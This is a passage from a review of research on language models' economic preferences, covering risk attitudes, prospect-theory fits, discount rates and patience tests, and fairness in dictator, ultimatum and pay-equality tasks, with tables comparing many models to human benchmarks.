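A model may recommend a cautious plan because it puts a lot of weight on risk, or because it has overestimated the danger. The portfolio test avoids this ambiguity by stating the standard deviation, but real decisions rarely come with one. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each model to rate the danger from 0 to 100 and to make a decision. They gave the same tasks to 100 people and to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3 Max.

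In the first task, the model flies a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rates the danger. In the second, a triage task, it watches a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigns one of five urgency levels. In the third, it sees recent price changes for three assets and divides money among them. Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. In the triage task, a higher urgency level counts as more cautious. In the investment task, boldness depends mainly on the share of the money in the most volatile asset.

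They then fitted a curve to 100 trials per model and task:

log odds of choosing category k or a more cautious one = θₖ + s·x

Here x is the model's own danger rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, θₖ is a constant for each category, and s measures how sharply the model becomes more cautious as its rating rises. The curve gives an expected category for every danger rating. Averaging these over the whole scale gives one number between 1 and 5 for the model's attitude to risk. If two models both rate a market at 60 but one puts much more money into the volatile asset, this number reflects the difference.

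Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most to least cautious: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Ranking the models by sharpness s gave no such stable order. Grok 4, the sixth model, was the boldest of all six with the drone and the most cautious in triage and investment. It was also one of the less consistent models. Among triage cases that Grok 4 rated as similarly dangerous, only 66% of its decisions fell into its most common category, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

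Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across the three tasks when Grok 4 is excluded (coefficient = 1.00, p = 0.017). With all six models included, the coefficient is 0.62 (p is about 0.10). The better evidence comes from triage and investment alone, where the six models ranked in exactly the same order on both tasks, a match with a 1 in 720 probability of occurring by chance.

The drone task may also be a poor measure of caution. It counts moves up and down as corrections for the wind, but the wind pushes the drone sideways, so those moves can't undo the drift. A model may be making them just to steer around walls. Grok 4's reversal could therefore reflect how it steers rather than its attitude to risk.

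The six models were about as cautious as the average human participant, and they varied less than the 100 participants did. Sun and colleagues show this in a plot but don't give figures for the two spreads. Some of the difference in spread is expected, because six models will rarely cover as wide a range as 100 people. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, which probably made the individual estimates noisier and so more spread out. Sun and colleagues attribute the models' smaller spread to training that averages over many people's feedback, but their experiment doesn't test this.

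### Reasoning models and conversational models

Buchanan and Foster tested models that answer immediately. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, can behave quite differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles and compared their choices with those of someone who always takes the higher expected payoff.

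One pair offers an 80% chance of $5,000 or $3,500 for certain. The gamble pays $4,000 on average, so someone maximising their average payoff would take it, while someone sufficiently risk-averse would take the sure amount. The second pair offers a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, which have nearly the same average payoff. The third offers a 10% chance of $7 or a 20% chance of $4. Each pair also has a version with losses instead of gains. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for, and put each question to each model ten times.

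The models formed two clusters. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff-maximiser. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. The conversational and reasoning versions of several open models split the same way, which suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference.

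A model that almost always maximises the expected payoff is close to *risk neutral*, which means being unwilling to give up any expected payoff for a safer outcome. This result differs from Buchanan and Foster's but doesn't contradict it, because they tested different models in a different format, and stating a gamble's odds and payoffs encourages a model to calculate. A manager who gives a reasoning model such a gamble may well get advice that is too bold for a firm that can't afford to lose.

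Neither cluster behaved like the 360 human participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The participants' choices were almost unrelated to the payoff-maximiser's, with a correlation of 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had picked three pairs of gambles on which people are known to depart from risk neutrality. On these gambles, the reasoning models were much closer to risk neutrality than the participants were.

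Some of the conversational models' choices depended on factors unrelated to risk. Swapping the order of the two options often changed the choice, and so did switching from gains to losses. The switch to losses affected these models more than it affected people. Both changes had almost no effect on reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which is closer to what an investor sees. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. The conversational models moved well away from maximising payoffs and towards the human pattern, and the smaller open reasoning models also moved far from maximising. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising when they saw a history.

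Most models were closer to the payoff-maximiser when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of this shift, especially in conversational models. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the payoff-maximiser with either kind of explanation.

### Losses and prospect theory

The portfolio formula has no special place for losses. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, does. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and values them with

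v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss

The exponent α sets the curvature. (Several of the papers call it σ, which here already stands for the standard deviation.) When α is below 1, a second $100 adds less than the first, which makes the chooser cautious about gains. λ is *loss aversion*. At λ = 2, a loss weighs twice as much as a gain of the same size. A second formula turns each probability p into a decision weight:

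w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010) measured all three parameters for people in Vietnam and found α = 0.67, λ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685. With that γ, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 90% chance as about 77%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave Tanaka's 35 pairs of lotteries to seven models, 256 times each. They first checked whether prospect theory described the choices, requiring an average error of at most 0.20 in the predicted choice probabilities and a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10. This pseudo-R² measures the improvement over random guessing, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed. The other five passed, but their highest pseudo-R² was only 0.225.

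The estimates for those five models are easier to compare as dollar amounts. According to the fitted formula, a model will accept a coin toss that loses $100 on tails only if heads pays at least $100 × λ^(1/α).

| Chooser | α | λ | Win needed against an even chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Vietnam, 2010 | 0.67 | 2.63 | $423 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | About $2,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | $227 |
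| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | $138 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | $35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | Less than one cent |

Qwen2.5 7B's λ of 0.01 implies that it gives losses almost no weight, so it would accept a coin toss that risked a large loss for a small gain. This estimate is at the lower edge of the range that the fitting allowed, which Wang and colleagues read as a sign of irregular choices. GPT-5 Mini's estimate of exactly 4.000 may be at the upper edge. The estimates of α vary much less, and all are below the human value of 0.67. Wang and colleagues describe this as slightly weaker risk aversion than people's, but a lower α means more curvature, which suggests stronger risk aversion over gains.

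Wang and colleagues wanted the models' answers to resemble quick human judgements, so they turned off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. These restrictions also prevented the behaviour that Ge and colleagues found in reasoning models. GPT-5 Mini's extreme caution may therefore disappear when it is allowed to calculate.

Even for models that fit reasonably well, the estimates changed when words replaced the numerical probabilities. Wang and colleagues first found the percentage that each model treated as equal to a phrase such as "highly likely", by having it choose between the two. They then replaced the percentages in the original lotteries with phrases that closely matched them. Curvature stayed fairly stable for most models, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted considerably. Business plans often use words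 like "likely", so a loss-aversion estimate (λ) measured with exact percentages may not apply to them.

Marks and Vollberg found far less loss aversion in newer models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), they offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a coin-toss gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. They then estimated λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains. A λ near 1 means that losses and gains count about equally. The estimates ran from 0.88 to 1.59. For humans, they cite 2.25, the classic estimate, and 1.96, from a recent analysis that pools many studies.

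Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose a gamble over a sure amount at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models took the sure amount. This is very mild risk aversion, since choosing the sure amount in a tie doesn't reduce expected value. The older GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when its expected value was lower, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled at all. The stakes were small, so the result may not extend to larger sums, such as a company's reserves.

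Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how a gain or a loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses, whereas people rate the two about equally in this kind of task. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains near +50 and large losses near −25. When two of the models rated many outcomes together in one prompt, one rated gains and losses about equally and the other rated losses slightly more strongly. The ratings predicted choices no better than the money amounts did, so asking a model how painful a loss would be is a poor way to predict how it will invest.

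All these parameters need careful interpretation, because different sets of values can describe the same choices. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices of their 360 participants, and estimated α at 0.87 in one and 0.04 in the other. The estimates for the language models have the same problem. With stated odds, GPT-5.1 has an α of 0.87, which normally indicates caution, and Olmo 3 7B Think has an α of 1.33, which normally indicates a taste for risk. Yet each α, combined with the γ fitted alongside it, implies the payoff-maximising choice in all three pairs of gambles. Three pairs are too few to tell the two attitudes apart, and Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise.

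### Comparisons with people

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of people from four cities. It still provides the clearest evidence of models being more cautious than people who faced the same gambles, though both models are now old. Other comparisons have had mixed results.

| Study | Human benchmark | Models compared with those people |
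|---|---|---|
| *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* | People from four cities, same lotteries | More cautious |
| Buchanan and Foster | None | Unknown |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 people, same tasks | Near the average, with a narrower spread |
| Ge and colleagues | 360 Americans, same gambles | Reasoning models much closer to risk neutral, conversational models different from both |
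| Wang and colleagues | Published estimates from Vietnam | More cautious about gains, with loss aversion above or far below the human level |
| Marks and Vollberg | Published estimates of 2.25 and 1.96 | Much less loss averse |

There is good evidence that models are risk averse in one narrow sense. All twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested gave up some expected return for less variation when they answered immediately, and rewording the question never reversed this. These results don't show that models are more cautious than people, and the table gives little reason to think so in general. They also don't show that a reasoning model will give up any expected return for safety when it can work out the expected payoff.

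Human benchmarks also differ. The classic estimates of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 imply that a person needs a possible win of about $251 to accept the coin toss that could lose $100, compared with $423 for the people in Vietnam. Whether a model that needed $300 would count as more cautious than humans therefore depends on the benchmark.

The manager can work out her own β and compare it with the models'. Suppose she would choose the plan with a 35% standard deviation over the safe 6% plan only if its expected return were at least 15%. Setting the two plans' scores equal at that return gives her a β of about 0.007, the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini would take more risk than she wants, and Ministral 3, at least with the original wording, would take less.

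## Patience and the value of later rewards

Investments differ in when they pay off as well as in risk. A manager might have to choose between a small return next month and a large one in five years. If she asks a model for advice without saying how much she minds waiting, its recommendation will depend on how heavily it discounts later returns.

### Discount rates and present bias

A *discount rate* is the annual rate at which a chooser marks down money received later. If the rate r is constant, an amount X that arrives after T years is worth this much today:

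present value = X · exp(−rT)

The same formula implies that $100 now is worth as much to the chooser as $100 · exp(rT) after T years. At a rate of 5%, that is $105.13 after one year and $128.40 after five. (The extra 13 cents in the first figure come from continuous compounding.) A lower rate means the chooser is more patient.

With a constant rate, only the gap between two payments affects which one the chooser prefers. Someone who would rather have $120 in thirteen months than $100 in twelve must also prefer $120 in one month to $100 today. Many people don't, because they give extra weight to money they can have immediately. This is *present bias*, and economists often describe it with *hyperbolic discounting*:

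V = A / (1 + kD)

Under hyperbolic discounting, a delayed reward is worth A / (1 + kD) today, where A is the amount, D is the delay, usually in days, and k measures impatience. With k = 0.013, $120 in 30 days is worth $86, so the chooser takes $100 today instead. If both payments move back by a year, the $100 is worth $17.41 and the $120 is worth $19.56, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $120. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests models for this kind of reversal.

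### The EconEvals patience test

In the patience test that Fish and colleagues designed, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and explains its choice. The later sum ranges from $100.10 to $105 in 10-cent steps for a delay of one month, from $100.50 to $115 in 50-cent steps for six months, from $101 to $120 in $1 steps for one year, and from $111 to $250 in $1 steps for five years. They ask each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options in half of them, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

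For each delay, the answers form a curve showing how often the model waits at each value of X. A chooser with a constant rate r would never wait when X is below 100 · exp(rT) and always wait when it is above, so its curve would be a single step. Fish and colleagues compare the model's curve with the steps for all rates from 0% to 20%, in increments of 0.1%:

reliability at rate r = 1 − (area between the two curves) / (width of the range of X)

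They average this over the four delays. The *litmus score* is the rate with the highest average, and the *reliability score* is that average.

Suppose that, for the one-year delay alone, a model never waits for less than $104, always waits for more than $108, and waits half the time in between. Any step between $104 and $108 differs from the model's choices by half of that $4 stretch, or $2 out of a range of $19, so the reliability is 0.89. Rates from about 4% to 7.6% fit equally well, and in such a tie the litmus score is the middle rate, 5.8%.

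A model that answers at random has a reliability of 0.5. So does a model that always picks the first option, since reversing the order makes it wait exactly half the time. But a model that always waits, whatever the amount, gets a perfect reliability score and a rate close to zero. Such a model does poorly on the *competency score*, which is the share of correct answers when the prompt states the user's interest rate, from 1% to 20%. The values of X lie just above and just below the sum at which that user would be indifferent, so always waiting is correct only about half the time.

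### Implied rates for sixteen models

Fish and colleagues tested sixteen models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The last column below shows the result of applying the exponential formula to each model's five-year rate.

| Model | Implied rate, all delays | Reliability | One-month rate | Five-year rate | Sum in five years that matches $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 3.9% | $122 |
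| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 3.1% | 4.7% | $126 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 5.8% | 4.8% | $127 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 4.9% | $128 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 4.8% | 4.9% | $128 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.8% | $134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 6.8% | 5.5% | $132 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 6.6% | 6.9% | $141 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 5.6% | $132 |
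| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.0% | $135 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 6.6% | 9.0% | $157 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 12.1% | 8.3% | $151 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | 12.4% | 5.6% | $132 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 8.5% | $153 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 9.0% | $157 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 12.6% | $188 |

Every model tested for competency scored at least 0.94. Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro before that part of the test. The models can therefore apply a discount rate when they have one, so bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain the differences in the table. Reliability tended to be higher for newer models.

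Suppose the manager is considering a project that costs $100 now and returns $140 in five years. At GPT-5's overall rate of 4.9%, the $140 is worth $110 today, so the project passes. At Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 11.3%, it is worth $80 and the project fails. The project breaks even at a rate of 6.7%, and some of the sixteen models have rates above that while others have rates below it.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the user's name affected the implied rates by adding one of 36 names to the prompt and repeating the one-year questions on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance, and the name had no significant effect overall. The model's share is so high largely because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-year rate is more than twice that of any of the other five. Gemini was also the only model whose rates differed by gender, averaging 13.0% for women's names and 12.3%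 for men's. However, adding a name changes a prompt very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell sharply when the format of the prices changed, and the name test doesn't rule out a similar effect in these six models.

### Rates that vary with the delay

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's discount rate falls from 24.8% at one month to 9.0% at five years, so its overall rate of 11.3% is a poor guide to long projects. If the manager's project returned $165 in five years, it would be worth accepting at the five-year rate but not at the overall rate. The $140 project is not worth accepting at either rate.

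Fourteen of the sixteen models have a higher discount rate at one month than at one year. Hyperbolic discounting would produce this, but so would a small fixed cost of waiting, the explanation Fish and colleagues suggest. Someone with a 5% rate who also wants a flat 50 cents for waiting would seem to have a rate of 11% at one month and 5.1% at five years. In one of its twenty answers to the question, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, and one reason it gave was that $5 wouldn't compensate most users for waiting.

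Neither explanation fits the longer delays. Both predict that the rate keeps falling, but it rises between one year and five years in twelve of the sixteen models. Some rises are tiny (GPT-5's rate goes from 4.7% to 4.9%), but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's goes from 5.7% to 9.0%. A single rate may therefore not describe the advice a model gives a manager choosing between a quick project and a slow one.

### People, companies and banks as benchmarks

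Psychologists often measure human patience with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives $80 today or $85 in 157 days as a typical item. Anyone who waits for the $85 has a discount rate (k) below 0.0004.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to several models. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had a k of 0.0025, while Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had 0.0016. For comparison, they cite a k of 0.013 for the control group in a 1999 study of heroin users. By the hyperbolic formula, a person with that k would need $139 in 30 days to give up $100 today, and the models would need between $105 and $108.

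These k values are daily hyperbolic discount rates, so they can't be compared directly with the annual rates in the EconEvals table, but the dollar amounts can be roughly compared. In the EconEvals test, even Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model at a one-month delay, would wait for about $102. The questionnaire uses smaller amounts, which people discount more steeply, and the models may be copying this pattern. On both tests, the models look far more patient than the people in the control group.

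Companies instead use a *hurdle rate*, the minimum yearly return they require before approving a project. If the manager's company sets it at 10%, a $100 project must return $161 after five years. Fifteen of the sixteen models would accept less, so her finance department would consider them too patient. The comparison is a little unfair because hurdle rates usually include a margin for projects that fail, whereas the test presents the later payment as certain.

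The models look slightly impatient when their choices are compared with the interest on a savings account. Ross and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rational discount rate for money, because the right one depends on things like interest rates. If the manager's bank pays 4% and she doesn't need the cash, she should accept any safe offer that pays more than 4%. Fourteen of the sixteen models would turn down some of those offers.

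### Other tests of patience

By contrast, Goli and Singh (2024) found two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, very impatient. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward whatever the interest rate, while GPT-4's choices did depend on the rate. The newer models' high reliability scores suggest that this has improved, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is less encouraging. It varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, with later rewards of about $25, $55 or $85. A sensible chooser waits more often when the premium is larger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, including several reasoning models.

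Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that a model's patience can depend on how it is measured. For each item in the Kirby questionnaire, they raised or lowered the later sum until the model's answer flipped, going up to twenty times the immediate sum. With this method, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, making it less patient than the human controls. When the model had to reason first, its answer flipped on only 10 of the 27 items. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, after citing possible inflation earlier in the same search as a reason to refuse $85. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and none of these studies ran the same search on a large one, so the result mainly suggests that questionnaires can mislead, and it may not hold for the models companies use.

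Telling a model to be patient doesn't always work. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a few cents soon and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which choice they would start to wait. They then repeated the test, telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, shifted nearly as much as possible. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to think of the future. No model's answers depended on whether the prompt placed it in Iran, the United States or Europe.

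This test has a very coarse scale. Its most patient answer corresponds to accepting 19 cents now instead of 20 cents in four weeks, a rate of about 67% a year. Every model in the EconEvals table has a rate far below that, so the test can't be used to distinguish them. The test does show whether a model follows a vague instruction about time. The same version of GPT-4o scored 0.98 for competency in EconEvals, where the prompt stated the interest rate. The manager would therefore probably do better to state a rate than to ask for "long-term thinking".

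Patience is also harder to measure when a decision has several stages. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models search for a job, accepting a wage offer or holding out for a better one. A patient searcher holds out longer, so the choices imply a discount rate. These choices were less consistent and easier to disturb than the same models' choices about sharing money. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) also found that social preferences measured in standard tasks did not consistently predict what models did in strategic games. They didn't test patience in this way, but a discount rate measured on $100 questions could easily fail to carry over to a full business plan.

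### Time preference inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that determine these choices. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. Their main method, *activation patching*, starts with two prompts that lead to different choices. The researchers copy one component's internal values from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second, then measure how much the choice shifts. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to predict the preference from the model's internal values.

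Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and all except the probes picked out the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between tokens. In these layers, time spans from seconds to centuries form clusters roughly in order of length. Between the user's message and the model's answer, this graded information becomes a two-way signal for the short-term or long-term option. Adding a suitable set of numbers to the values at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. These layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so they aren't dedicated to patience.

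The model often chose badly even though the network contained this information. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told it that the outcome would count only if it came within one, two or five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. Of the 29 other models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always or almost always chose correctly. The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short option". This is hard to establish from the test, because when the later payment is due in ten years, the crude rule and the correct one give the same answers.

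When there is no deadline, a model's choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later shows its preference. Taking $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months makes sense at any discount rate below about 17%. Every model in the EconEvals table has a rate below that, so all of them should take the later sum. GPT-5.4 did so 62.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 81% of the time, and both always waited when the later sum was $300,000 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the long-term option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Its overall figure of 55% is therefore almost entirely due to position bias rather than a balanced attitude to time.

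## Fairness and equality

Business decisions also affect who gets money. A manager who raises prices during a shortage takes more from her customers, and one who gives the best-paid work to her fastest employees widens the pay gap among her staff. If she doesn't say how much these effects matter to her, a model's advice will depend on how much weight it gives to fairness.

### Snow shovels and split money

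In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published a survey of people in Toronto and Vancouver. One question was about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. About 82% of people called this unfair or very unfair.

Horton and his co-authors put the question to GPT-4. Each prompt gave the model one of six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and a new price of $16, $20, $40 or $100. GPT-4 always called the $20 price unfair or very unfair when it had a left-wing identity. It was more accepting when it had a conservative or libertarian one, although a few of the conservative answers objected to $100. All 100 answers were identical in about half of the 24 combinations of identity and price, which would be very unusual for 100 people.

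The political label had a large effect compared with the price. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), each extra dollar lowered the rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points, so going from $16 to $100 lowered it by between 0.3 and 0.8. When the researchers translated the question into ten other languages, changing "moderate" to "socialist" lowered the rating by 0.6. The left-right pattern also appeared in stories about other products, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday, and in ten versions that GPT-4 wrote to produce different answers. GPT-4 was therefore not just repeating the shovel study, though it may have been repeating political stereotypes. Because every prompt assigned a political identity, the experiment doesn't show what GPT-4 would tell a manager who asked about a price rise without mentioning politics.

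The same paper does test models without a persona, using games from a 2002 study by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In these games, one person chooses between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In one game, the options are 400 each, or 375 for the chooser and 750 for the stranger. In the original study, 52% of the human subjects chose the equal split.

Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model tended to choose the option with the larger total payoff, while Llama 3 70B was more selfish. None of them chose much like the human subjects. Adding a one-line persona changed the models' choices almost completely. Models told to care only about fairness nearly always chose the option with the smaller gap between payoffs, and those told to care about the total or their own payoff followed that instruction just as reliably. An exception was a game in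 which the equal option left both players with nothing. All the human subjects chose the unequal option, and the DeepSeek model and Llama 3 70B also did not choose the equal one, even with the fairness persona.

Horton and his co-authors then looked for the mixture of personas that best reproduced the human choices. About half of the mixture was self-interested, and most of the rest cared about the total payoff. The fairness persona got a weight of 10% for GPT-4o and zero for the other three models. These mixtures roughly halved the prediction error on a new set of games. At least in these games, then, a model that always equalised payoffs would imitate people poorly.

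### Dictator and ultimatum games

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who must accept it. People give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the game, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using ten neutral wordings. The models typically split the money evenly. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B more often kept the larger share.

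Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the money in the dictator game, yet it looked selfish in the Charness-Rabin games. The dictator game lets the model name any split, while each Charness-Rabin game offers only two fixed ones. Neither study tested whether this explains the difference in results. Irrelevant details also affected some models' choices. For example, Gemini gave away far more when the currency appeared in the prompt as "BTC" than when it appeared as "Bitcoin".

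An even split is not clear evidence of generosity, because a language model loses nothing by giving money away. Einwiller and colleagues mention this absence of self-interest as one possible explanation for even splits, along with a reliance on fairness as a safe answer. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4% of the money with no persona, close to the 49.1% it gave when told to be generous and well above the 22.1% it gave when told to be selfish.

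The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to offer a decent share. People offer about 40% on average and reject about 16% of offers. A formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 describes behaviour in both games:

U = own money − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far the chooser is ahead)

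When the chooser is ahead, giving away $1 costs her $1 but narrows the gap by $2. She will therefore keep giving until the split is equal if β is above 0.5, and give nothing if it is below. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a β of 0.542 for Google's Gemma, just enough for an equal split. As the second player, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. The study's α of 0.454 fits this badly, because the formula implies that a player with that α would reject anything below about 24% of the money. A negotiator who offers half and accepts very small offers would be expensive for an employer.

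In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models, whose average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 20% to 60% of the stake. Only Qwen2.5 14B came within five percentage points of the human average, and no model matched human giving in the dictator game.

Bin Tareaf also checked whether the models' rejections followed the incentives. In one version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so accepting less than that meant losing money. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, consistently rejected lower offers and accepted the rest. Qwen3 8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its cutoff was therefore near a third of the money, and people often refuse offers below that share in the ordinary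 game. This looks more like a remembered rule than a judgement about fairness or money. All twelve models are small by current standards.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that, among larger commercial models, Anthropic's offered 40% to 50% and OpenAI's newest offered less. These figures are less precise than they look because the nine most capable models played each setup only once.

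### Equal pay or more revenue

In these games, the model divides money that is supposedly its own. In Fish and colleagues' equality test, the model divides work and pay among other people, which is closer to a task a manager would delegate.

In each of 30 periods, the model assigns four tasks of different sizes to four workers. A worker's pay depends only on the size of the task. The company's revenue from a task is its size multiplied by the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19. The model isn't given these numbers at the start but can infer them from the earnings reports. The prompt sets two conflicting goals, maximising revenue and minimising differences in the workers' total pay, without specifying how to weigh them.

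Suppose the tasks in one period have sizes 10, 30, 70 and 130. Matching the largest task to the most productive worker, and so on down the ranking, brings in 3,600. The best-paid worker earns 130 and the worst-paid earns 10. If the model instead rotates the tasks so that everyone earns the same over time, revenue from tasks like these averages 2,400. In the actual test, equal pay reduces revenue by about 30% from its maximum. The total wage bill is the same either way, so the workers as a group don't receive any of the lost revenue.

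The litmus score measures where the model's assignments fall between the most equal result (0) and the one with the most revenue (1). Revenue varies over a much wider range than the pay gap does, so by the published formula the score is close to the share of the extra revenue that the model captured. This gives a rough conversion, used in the third column:

revenue as a share of the maximum ≈ 0.70 + 0.30 × score

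| Model | Score | Approximate share of maximum revenue | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 91% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 80% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 77% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 76% | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 76% | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 75% | 0.91 |
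| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 73% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 72% | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 72% | 0.94 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 72% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 71% | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 71% | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 70% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 70% | 0.99 |

Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below 0.35, on the side of equality. A low score could also come from incompetence, because assigning tasks at random earns about as much revenue as equal pay. Fish and colleagues therefore reran the test with one goal at a time. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had a competency score of at least 0.92, so those models could have earned much more revenue if they had aimed for it.

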